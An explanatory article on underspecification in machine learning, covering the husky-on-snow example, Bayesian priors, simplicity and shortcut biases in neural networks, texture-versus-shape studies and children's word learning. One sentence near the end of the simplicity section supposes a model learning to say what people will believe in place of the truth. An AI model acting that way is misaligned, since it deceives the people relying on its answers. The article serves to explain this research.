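# Using human language to choose between hypotheses that fit the training data equally well

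## When the training data fit more than one rule

A machine learning system is trained on example inputs paired with the right answers. It adjusts itself until its own answers match, and so learns a rule that it can apply to new inputs. Very often, several rules fit the examples equally well but can give different answers on a new input. Which rule a neural network learns then depends, by default, on some mixture of its design, its earlier training and chance. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have asked whether human judgement could decide instead, and whether ordinary language, such as a description, an instruction or an explanatory document, could convey that judgement during training.

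*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Beth Barnes, 2021), a post based on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, gives a small example. A program must learn to name dog breeds from a set of labelled photographs. Every husky in that set stands on snow and, let us suppose, no other breed does. The program must then label a second set, in which some of the huskies stand on grass. It may have learned that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it may just as well have learned that any picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules get every labelled photograph right, but only the first will recognise a husky on grass.

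D is the labelled training data, and D* is the set of new inputs, possibly unlike those in D, that need answers. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input, including those not in D. Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each comes separately from the same source, so that training and test cases are alike. The huskies in D and D* do not meet this condition. A learning problem is underspecified when several hypotheses fit D equally well but disagree on new inputs.

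### Why more photographs do not help

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should shift belief between hypotheses. The prior, P(h), is how plausible a hypothesis h is before the data are seen. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability that h gives to the observed labels. The posterior, P(h | D), is how plausible h is afterwards, and it is proportional to prior times likelihood. For two hypotheses the rule takes a convenient form:

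posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under h₁ ÷ likelihood under h₂)

Suppose a person who knows dogs finds the fluffy-dog rule 19 times as plausible as the white-pixels rule before seeing any labels, and each rule gives a probability of 0.9 to the label on each husky photograph in D, which leaves some room for mistakes. Ten photographs then have a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. A thousand photographs have a likelihood of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ under either rule, which still leaves the odds at 19 to 1. Similarly, if a neural network's built-in biases favor the white-pixels rule by 4 to 1, those odds won't change as long as all the huskies are photographed on snow.

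A single photograph on which the two rules disagree would change this. Suppose it shows a dog standing on grass and is labelled "husky", and the fluffy-dog rule gives that label a probability of 0.9 while the white-pixels rule gives it 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the network's odds for the fluffy-dog rule over the white-pixels rule rise from 1:4 to 22.5:1. If no such photograph is available, the remaining option is to improve the prior.

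### Noise, small samples and spurious correlations

Other faults in a data set produce similar-looking errors but need different remedies. Label noise, where some of the answers in D are wrong, slows learning but doesn't stop it. If one label in ten is wrong, then on photographs where two rules disagree, each right label multiplies the odds for the true rule by nine and each wrong label divides them by nine. Ten such photographs, one of them mislabeled, still multiply the odds by 9⁸, about 43 million.

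A small sample can also leave rules tied, but more data from the same source will break the tie. If one in ten huskies in the source stands on grass, twenty photographs will show only huskies on snow about 12 per cent of the time, and two hundred will do so less than once in a billion. Extra data do not resolve underspecification, because the source never produces a case that would distinguish the rules.

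In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use an epidemic model, with no neural network, to show how the same data can fit more than one rule. Infections grow at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the case counts determine only the difference between the transmission rate and one divided by the duration. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten days of infectiousness gives 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.45 with four days. The two settings produce nearly the same early curve, but by the model's equations about 30 per cent of the population are ill at the peak in the ten-day case and about 12 per cent in the four-day case. With other pairs of values, D'Amour and colleagues obtained peaks that differed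 by orders of magnitude, and which forecast they got depended on where the fitting procedure started.

People most often confuse underspecification with spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the system will be used. The two overlap in the husky case, where the link between snow and huskies is perfect, but a spurious correlation may be only partial. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, builds a toy world of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints, with a parameter α that sets the strength of the tendency. At α = 1, every pizza review is positive and every sushi review is negative, so a rule that uses only the dish fits the data as well as a rule that uses the verdict. At α = 0.8, one review in ten breaks the pattern, and the dish rule gets those reviews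 wrong, which is evidence against it.

Data can also favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors that the pictured skin may not have contained, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse on D. A better prior would have had to outweigh this evidence, which is harder than choosing between rules that fit D equally well. Identically trained networks should all rely on the ink if D favours it, but may learn different rules if D fits several equally well.

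Statistics alone cannot identify which correlations are spurious. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a good review. People need knowledge of restaurants and English to recognize that only the link with "amazing" is likely to hold for different customers. Eisenstein's central argument is that any useful definition of spuriousness requires such knowledge.

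### Why every learner needs a prior

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future date, say the first day of 2100, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The first rule predicts that an emerald first examined in 2100 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems contrived depends on the starting vocabulary. We need a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of using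 it in predictions, while "grue" has no such record. The preference for "green" therefore comes from the history of a language rather than from the observed emeralds.

A learner that treated every hypothesis fitting the training data as equally plausible would learn nothing about new examples. Suppose D* contains ten photographs, each to be labelled husky or not. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label them, and each of these, combined with the correct answers on D, is a hypothesis that fits D perfectly. If all of them are equally plausible beforehand, any given photograph is labelled husky in exactly 512, so the learner gives it a probability of one half, however large D is. A method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) add in *Predicting is not Understanding* that the right bias depends on the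 task. Recognising birds in a street calls for attention to shape over background, while for traffic signs or medical images it may be sensible to put colour or texture first.

### What happens when the same network is trained again

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the examples. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A prompt is the text someone gives a language model when using it, and it does not change the weights.

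Each training run also has a random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples but contains no information about the task. If runs that differ only in the seed score equally on held-out i.i.d. data but differently on other data, then the data and the training method don't fully determine what the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues turned this into a standard test and applied it to image recognition, medical imaging, language and hospital records. They compared each model's validation score (on held-out i.i.d. data) with its scores on stress tests, which are inputs designed to expose one particular behavior.

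Their language case used the 340-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model. They pretrained it five times on the same general text, using a different seed each time, then fine-tuned each copy twenty times on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All hundred models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the standard test set. Their scores varied much more on HANS, one of the stress tests, which contains pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. The validation score hardly predicted the HANS score, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (95 per cent interval −0.14 to 0.27). Models that shared a pretraining seed also tended to resemble one another after fine-tuning.

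McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT a hundred times and got validation scores between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, which test whether a model correctly rejects the inference from "the doctor visited the lawyer" to "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50 per cent, so even the best run had not learned the grammar well. Still, the runs seem to have reached different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found the models using syntax and the models matching words in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them.

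D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned thirty copies of a bigger model, BiT, all from the same starting point, which had been pretrained on a far larger collection. They stress-tested the models on corrupted versions of the ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

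| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Underspecification explains the spread between models, shown in brackets, but not the fall in accuracy from 76 to 20 per cent on pixelated pictures, which all the ResNets shared. The spread is more than twenty times as large for pixelated pictures as for ordinary ones, but only a few times as large for changes in brightness, so the training data can determine a model's behaviour closely in one respect and loosely in another. More pretraining data raised BiT's average accuracy but did not remove the spread.

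Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a thousand smaller ResNets on ImageNet and separated real differences between runs from the luck of a finite test set. On pictures like the training pictures, the real differences had a standard deviation of only 0.034 percentage points. The runs are therefore about equally good on familiar inputs, and choosing the best of them by validation score selects mostly for luck. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set that departs from the training distribution, the standard deviation was 0.257 percentage points, more than seven times as much. Jordan writes that it is unknown why the differences appear under such a shift. In medical imaging, allowing for variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another, according to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical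 Claims of Model Superiority* (2025).

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the most detailed recent results come from small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks, identical except for the random seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each network on a new task, computing angles between pairs of cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all inside or all outside the Americas. Median accuracy on new examples of this kind was 89 per cent. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although the networks' final pretraining losses (the error that training reduces) were within 5 per cent of one another.

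Yang and Park could also transfer the advantage from one network to another. When they trained two poor networks to imitate the internal representations of a good one, accuracy on mixed examples rose to 27 and 28 per cent. When they trained them to imitate only its outputs, accuracy stayed very low. In this setting, part of what serves as the network's prior is how pretraining has arranged its knowledge, which can't be seen from its loss or its answers. The geometry task is artificial, but Yang and Park also saw gains on unfamiliar questions when they repeated the transfer in two Pythia language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters.

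Chance does not always determine which rule a model learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) built training data that fit two rules for turning an English statement into a question: moving the first auxiliary verb, or moving the main one. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but the training questions included nothing like it. Models trained from fifty random seeds all scored 100 per cent on ambiguous test sentences. When the training data contained only ambiguous questions, all fifty also failed to learn the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary.

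The researchers then added a second exercise, in which the network copied statements. When those statements had clauses in the middle, as in "the unicorn who doesn't sing", most runs switched to the correct rule, even though the training questions were still just as ambiguous. With a mixture of statement types, the result again depended on the random seed, and the runs that stabilised scored near either 100 or 0 per cent on the sentences that distinguish the rules. Fifty out of fifty runs favouring the same rule is too consistent to be luck. Networks have their own biases, including a simplicity bias, which favours rules that are simple by some measure, though not necessarily a human one.

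## Which rule a neural network picks by default

Qin and colleagues' networks preferred the wrong grammatical rule because of ordinary engineering choices, though nobody had programmed that preference. Such choices include the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), the initialisation (the weights' starting values), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and regularisation (any added pressure towards, for example, small weights). Together they act as an implicit prior, because they make some rules more likely than others before the network is trained on any labels.

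Even a single artificial neuron shows the effect of architecture. Consider a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the bias can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Sixteen rules are possible on two such inputs. Twelve of the 27 settings produce "always answer 0", four produce "always answer 1", eleven other rules get one setting each, and three rules, including "answer 1 if the inputs differ", get none. If the training data contain only the two cases in which the first input is 0, both labelled 0, four rules fit. Because of the way the neuron adds, 12 of the 15 settings that fit produce "always answer 0", so a random choice among them gives that rule 80 per cent of the time.

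Much larger networks have a similar bias. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), common combinations of architecture, initialisation and training induce a distribution over functions that puts exponentially less weight on complex functions than on simple ones. Part of this bias exists even before training, according to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025).

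The optimiser can also influence which rule the network picks. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on a batch of examples. The network therefore tends to start with the features that reduce the error fastest, and once the error is close to zero, it has little pressure to learn others. Engineers mostly choose starting weights and step sizes to make training fast and stable, but D'Amour and colleagues point out that these choices, like the random seed, can affect what the model does in a new setting.

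Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, comes closest to an explicit prior. It adds λ‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this amounts to assuming before training that each weight follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ). Because this prior is over weights, finding out what it implies about huskies would require working out which rule each setting of millions of weights computes.

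### What counts as simple

An exact definition of simplicity needs a language. Fix a language c that can express every rule as a string of bits. The description length L_c(h) of a rule h is the length of the shortest string that states h in c. A learner that favours short descriptions can use the prior

P(h) ∝ 2^(−L_c(h))

so that each extra bit halves a rule's prior plausibility. When c is a general-purpose programming language, L_c(h) is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

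Ray Solomonoff built a universal prior on this idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). Imagine writing a computer program by flipping a coin for each bit. Any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the random program prints it:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

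The sum leaves out programs that extend another one on the list. Short programs contribute most to it, but every computable pattern gets some weight. A learner with this prior would therefore eventually predict any computable sequence well. No computer can calculate M exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce a given output.

Switching programming languages changes every rule's description length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. With enough informative data, the constant stops mattering. An underspecified problem never provides such data, so the choice of language can permanently determine which rule is picked.

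In the husky example, a language of 64 pixel operations, such as "select the lower half" or "count", needs 6 bits per operation. The white-pixels rule might take ten operations, or 60 bits. A program that recognises huskies from raw pixels is far longer (100,000 bits, for illustration). English with a vocabulary of 32,768 words needs 15 bits per word, so "husky" takes 15 bits and "most pixels in the lower half of the picture are white" takes 165. For the same rules and photographs, the English prior makes the husky rule 2¹⁵⁰ times as probable as the white-pixels rule, while the pixel prior favours the white-pixels rule by a still larger factor. "Husky" is short only because English speakers have already learned what huskies look like, and a translator from English into pixel operations would have to contain that knowledge.

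Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a rule's description length depends on the learner, whose basic operations may already contain knowledge about the task. They suggest that pretraining helps a neural network because it puts some structure into the weights, which makes a complex but reliable rule easier to learn afterwards.

Nobody can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of what a large network has learned, so researchers use looser measures. Some count the straight pieces in the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels. Others count the directions in the input that a rule depends on, or the inputs it has to combine at once. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that two-layer networks tend to use few directions, and that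 transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn interactions among few inputs before those among many. It also calls the bias "still not fully explained". *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* proposes a measure based on frequency, roughly how rapidly the output varies as the input changes.

These measures can conflict. "The picture has an odd number of white pixels" can be written as a very short program, but it depends on every pixel at once, and gradient descent is known to be bad at learning such rules. The white-pixels rule for huskies is simple by most of these measures. It adds up brightness over half the picture and compares the sum with a threshold, so a linear classifier can implement it.

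### Networks that ignore a harder feature

How far a network will go for a simple rule was the subject of an experiment by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, who measured simplicity by counting straight pieces. Each example in their artificial data was a list of fifty numbers. One number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. Each of the other forty-nine fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so a rule based on it needed four cuts. Any one of the fifty was enough to get every label right. (The researchers also rotated the data, so that no feature lined up with a single input.)

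After training, the researchers shuffled a feature among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. They measured performance with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation of the classes. Shuffling the one simple feature lowered the score to 0.5, while shuffling all forty-nine complex features left it at 1.0 and barely changed the networks' confidence scores. Raising the number of complex features to 249 made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex ones and got everything right.

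A version with pictures gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers, trained on 50,000 such images, relied entirely on the digit. The photographs also predicted the label well, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4 per cent when it had only the photographs. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the experiment with ResNet-18 and reports about 99 per cent accuracy measured against the digit labels.

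Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that the best single cut got only 95 per cent of labels right, while every complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted every label. The networks still used the simple feature and scored 94 to 95 per cent on new examples. They got between 98 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples right, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions. Their reliance on the simple feature did more than break a tie, because a rule that got every example right was available. However, the data are artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to ordinary data sets.

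Part of what makes a feature easy for a network to learn can be measured before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Linear classifiers fitted to the internal activity of untrained networks identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. When networks were trained on data in which two of these properties predicted the label equally well, they followed the same order, relying more on colour than shape and more on shape than texture. Sometimes the property they relied on less became harder to identify from their internal activity than it had been before training.

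In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). They built data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that did so less often but had a stronger signal. Deep networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, for instance when the shortcut was correct 85 per cent of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single layer of nonlinear units introduced it, and more layers increased it.

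The researchers got the same effect in images of a coloured circle and a coloured square by varying how many pixels each shape covered. When the circle was four times as available as the square, ResNet-18 leaned towards it even if the circle's colour was the less reliable guide to the label. Snow has a similar advantage over a husky, since it may fill half the photograph. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a related pattern in two widely used photographic data sets, one of birds and one of faces, where the shortcut labels were more available to the network than the true labels by the paper's own measure.

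Shah and colleagues found that training several networks and pooling their answers does not solve the problem, because every network used the simple feature. It may still be possible to learn the harder rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network with two outputs that must both fit the labelled data but make statistically independent predictions on new, unlabelled images. If the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, the aim is for one output to track the animal and the other the background. A person then labels one or more images on which the outputs disagree, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the better output. When the shortcut matched the label perfectly in training, four such labels gave better results than two fine-tuning methods achieved with 128. The method still needs someone who knows the correct labels for these images.

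### Texture and shape

People, including young children, tend to classify solid objects by shape. To find out whether image classifiers do the same, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used a program that repaints one image in the style of another. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories, and shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that matched either cue:

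shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias, % |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted ImageNet | 81 |

The last row comes from a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but there is little need for it to do so on ordinary ImageNet. A modified network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the right label among its top five predictions 70 per cent of the time, against 92.9 per cent for the full network. On the repainted pictures, the patch network reached only 10 per cent.

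The result became a standard illustration of how machine and human vision differ, but later work has questioned the test. The repainting program covers the whole picture with texture, including the background, while the object's outline takes up only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by as much as training on repainted pictures had. Hermann and colleagues cite a similar finding, in which models relied more on shape as the background texture faded. Some of the apparent preference for texture may therefore be a preference for whatever covers the most pixels. The preference also depends on the textures and shapes used, since the networks of Hermann and Lampinen favoured shape over texture on their drawn objects.

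*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises further objections. People often cannot recognise the textures in the conflict pictures. Agreement between observers was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the researchers' own new set of pictures. When ImageNet-trained networks could answer with any label, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21 per cent, so the published ratios ignore most of the networks' answers. A ratio also hides the level of performance, because a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

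The new test uses clean shape pictures and clean texture pictures, and measures how highly the network ranks the right label for each. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on this test, which is almost exactly neutral, and 0.77 on the conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues say this agrees with a 2025 study by Burgert and colleagues, which found no strong reliance on texture in the same network. But the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue by itself, so a network could recognise both equally well and still follow texture when the two conflict. When the training data fit both rules, what matters is which cue the network follows in a conflict.

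Large vision models tend to prefer shape. Kim and colleagues tested three versions each of OpenCLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. All six preferred shape by a statistically significant margin on the new test, while on the older pictures only one of the three OpenCLIP models did. Since DINOv2 trains without captions, language cannot be the only cause of this preference. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) attributes its models' reliance on shape to a training regime modelled on how human vision develops.

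*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into internal representations, still rely mostly on texture when tested on pictures with conflicting shape and texture made from a smaller version of ImageNet. Adding language guidance during training shifted the encoders markedly towards shape. In models that accept written instructions, the wording of a prompt can also change the preference.

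### When the simple rule is the intended one

Simplicity bias can work for or against people's intentions, and Marty and colleagues built an experiment in which it does both. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. A strip of pixels at the edge, called a watermark, could be a better clue than the digit itself, but a network could use it only by memorising many arbitrary patterns, and it would not work in new settings. The intended rule, which used the digit's shape, was more complex than the colour rule and less complex than the watermark rule.

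They model the network as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost in bits, L + N × d. L is the rule's description length, N the number of training examples, and d the number of extra bits per example that the rule needs because its predictions are imperfect. Minimising this total is equivalent to maximising the posterior under a prior of 2^(−L). A more complex rule overtakes a simpler one when

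N = (L_complex − L_simple) ÷ (d_simple − d_complex)

Suppose the colour rule takes 50 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per example, the digit rule takes 500 bits and wastes 0.05, and the watermark rule takes 5,000 bits and wastes none. The network uses colour up to 1,800 examples, the digit from there to 90,000, and the watermark after that. The preference for simple rules hurts below 1,800 examples, where it keeps the network from using the digit, but helps between 1,800 and 90,000, where it keeps the network from using the watermark. Beyond 90,000 examples, more data of the same kind would make the network less reliable in new settings.

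Marty and colleagues tested the two boundaries separately and saw both kinds of switch in real networks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations, though the real networks moved from one feature to another gradually, where the theory predicts a jump. The way the researchers estimated L also limits what this agreement can explain. They trained networks on data in which only one feature carried information and added up the extra error made before learning settled. A rule therefore counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, whether or not a person would find it simple.

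The husky example is a special case of the same formula. Both rules fit every photograph equally well, so d is the same for both, the denominator is zero, and there is no switching point. At every N, the network learns whichever rule has the shorter description for it. Alignment researchers worry about a similar tie between answering truthfully and saying what people will believe.

Researchers disagree about whether simplicity explains why networks do well on familiar data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that classical learning theory defines simplicity for a whole class of models and proves that it leads to good generalisation, whereas recent accounts define it for individual models and have no such proof. The essay also discusses an argument that traces the bias to ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.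 According to that argument, the bias is nearly optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data.

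## What human priors are and how language carries them

Most people would choose the fluffy-dog rule for huskies without seeing a husky on grass. That preference is a human prior. The term can mean a person's immediate answer, or their answer after thinking and finding out more. It can also mean a pattern that psychologists infer from how people generalise, whether or not those people could describe it.

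Suppose every object in D with the unfamiliar label "dax" is a slipper that looks like a rabbit. "Dax" might mean anything shaped like a rabbit, or anything people wear on their feet. The shape stands out at a glance, but someone who knows what the objects are for may decide that "dax" means footwear. *Beyond the Shape of Things*, which uses these slippers as an example of a misleading shape, reports that older children and adults put function before shape when they know the function, while infants and younger children typically go by shape. Maugh (1998), in *Objects’ Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development*, describes an experiment by psychologist Barbara Landau's team in which children were more likely to use "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of writing paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, though the rake and fork could have worked as combs.

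People's considered judgements draw on the most knowledge, so they seem the best guide for a machine, but they are slow and expensive to collect. It is easier to measure how people generalise, although this varies with their age and knowledge.

### How children extend a new word

The best-studied pattern is the shape bias, which was also used to test image classifiers. Landau, Smith and Jones reported it in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988). They showed children a wooden toy and called it a "dax". According to Scientific American, the researcher then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but were a different size or made of cloth or sponge, and others had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher either held up one toy and asked "is this a dax?" or held up two and asked which was the dax. Children mostly chose the toy with the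 same shape.

The early evidence for the shape bias was weak by today's standards. In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues acknowledge that the first experiment, which their co-author Linda Smith had helped run, had too small a sample and too little statistical power. However, *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, finds a robust overall effect, though most of the literature it covers concerns English-speaking children.

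Researchers disagree about whether children get the shape bias from language. Kucker and colleagues point out that the number of words a child can say predicts the bias better than age does, and that toddlers taught to attend to shape later learned nouns faster at home. But *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* found that three-year-olds also chose by shape when they were asked for an object of the same kind without hearing a new word. They may believe that shape is a good clue to what a thing is, in which case language would express a belief that children could also have acquired by handling objects.

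The particular language seems to matter too. English speakers say "a cup" but "some sand", and children who hear "a dax" tend to extend the word to things of the same shape, while "some dax" directs them to the material if the thing isn't solid. Kucker and colleagues also describe an experiment using objects with four short pipe cleaners that could pass for limbs. Japanese-speaking children, who heard the verb form that Japanese uses for living things, extended the new name only to objects that matched in both shape and texture, as if the objects were animals. English-speaking children went by shape alone, as if the objects were artefacts. There may therefore be no single human prior for a machine to copy, even about something as basic as what counts as the same sort of thing.

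### Why three Dalmatians suggest Dalmatians

Shape cannot settle every question about a new word. If someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word might mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. It might also mean dogs before next Monday and cats afterwards, much like Goodman's "grue". Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, modelled how people choose. The hypotheses in their model are possible meanings, and for the likelihood they assume that the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to. If a meaning h covers size(h) things, then n examples that all fit it have the likelihood

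P(examples | h) = (1 ÷ size(h))ⁿ

and any example that doesn't fit makes the likelihood zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. It favours narrower meanings, and favours them more strongly with each further example.

Kirby's University of Edinburgh lecture *Simulating Language 2* illustrates the arithmetic with a world of three Dalmatians, six dogs (including the Dalmatians) and nine animals (including the dogs). Seeing one Dalmatian called a fep has a likelihood of 1/3 if the word means Dalmatians, 1/6 if it means dogs and 1/9 if it means animals. For three Dalmatians called feps, the likelihoods are 1/27, 1/216 and 1/729.

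Suppose the learner finds "dog" four times as plausible as either of the others before seeing any examples. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling gives 30 per cent for Dalmatians, 60 for dogs and 10 for animals after one example. After three Dalmatians, the figures are 65, 33 and 2. All three examples are consistent with "dog", but drawing three Dalmatians at random from all dogs would be a suspicious coincidence.

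The probability that the word applies to a new object is the sum of the probabilities of all the meanings that include that object. A Labrador is a fep if the word means either dogs or animals, so the probability that it is a fep falls from 70 to 35 per cent. Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 adults to pick out the other feps from 24 photographs. The table compares these calculated probabilities with the adults' choices, averaged over similar trials with dogs, peppers and trucks.

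| Examples of a "fep" | Other dogs: calculation, % | Other dogs: adults, % | Other animals: calculation, % | Other animals: adults, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 70 | 76 | 10 | 9 |
| Three Dalmatians | 35 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Three different dogs | 100 | 91 | 7 | 4 |

The assumed prior was chosen to roughly fit the first row, so only the other rows test the idea. After three Dalmatians, the adults' choices fell more steeply than calculated, perhaps because the real world has far more than two dogs for every Dalmatian.

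Three- and four-year-olds behaved similarly. In one experiment, the researcher either named a single object three times or named three similar objects once each. Children extended the word to other members of the wider category, such as other kinds of dog, 40 per cent of the time when one object had been named and 6 per cent of the time when three had. They heard the word three times either way, so they seem to have tracked how many different objects it applied to. A learner that tracked only which features accompany the word could not do this, because dog features and Dalmatian features both accompany "fep" every time.

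This result is consistent with the husky example, where a thousand photographs left the odds unchanged, because the two calculations use different likelihoods. The husky calculation used the probability of each label given the photograph. Xu and Tenenbaum use the probability that someone choosing examples would choose these ones, so the selection of examples is itself evidence. That helps only if the selection is fair. If all the husky photographs came from one winter trip, a learner who took them for a random sample of huskies would grow steadily more confident that "husky" means a husky on snow, while a person who knew about the trip would not.

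The size principle also needs a strong prior, because with equal priors the best meaning would always be just the examples already seen. Xu and Tenenbaum built their prior by asking the adults to rate how similar pairs of objects were, then arranging the objects into a tree of nested clusters based on those ratings. The more distinct a cluster was from the next larger one, the higher its prior. One cluster contained roughly the dogs with a lot of white on their bodies. It was slightly smaller than the cluster of all dogs, so the size principle favoured it, but its prior was nearly six times lower (0.023 against 0.131). The low prior makes "white dogs" an unlikely meaning for much the same reason that a person would reject "white pixels" as a test for huskies.

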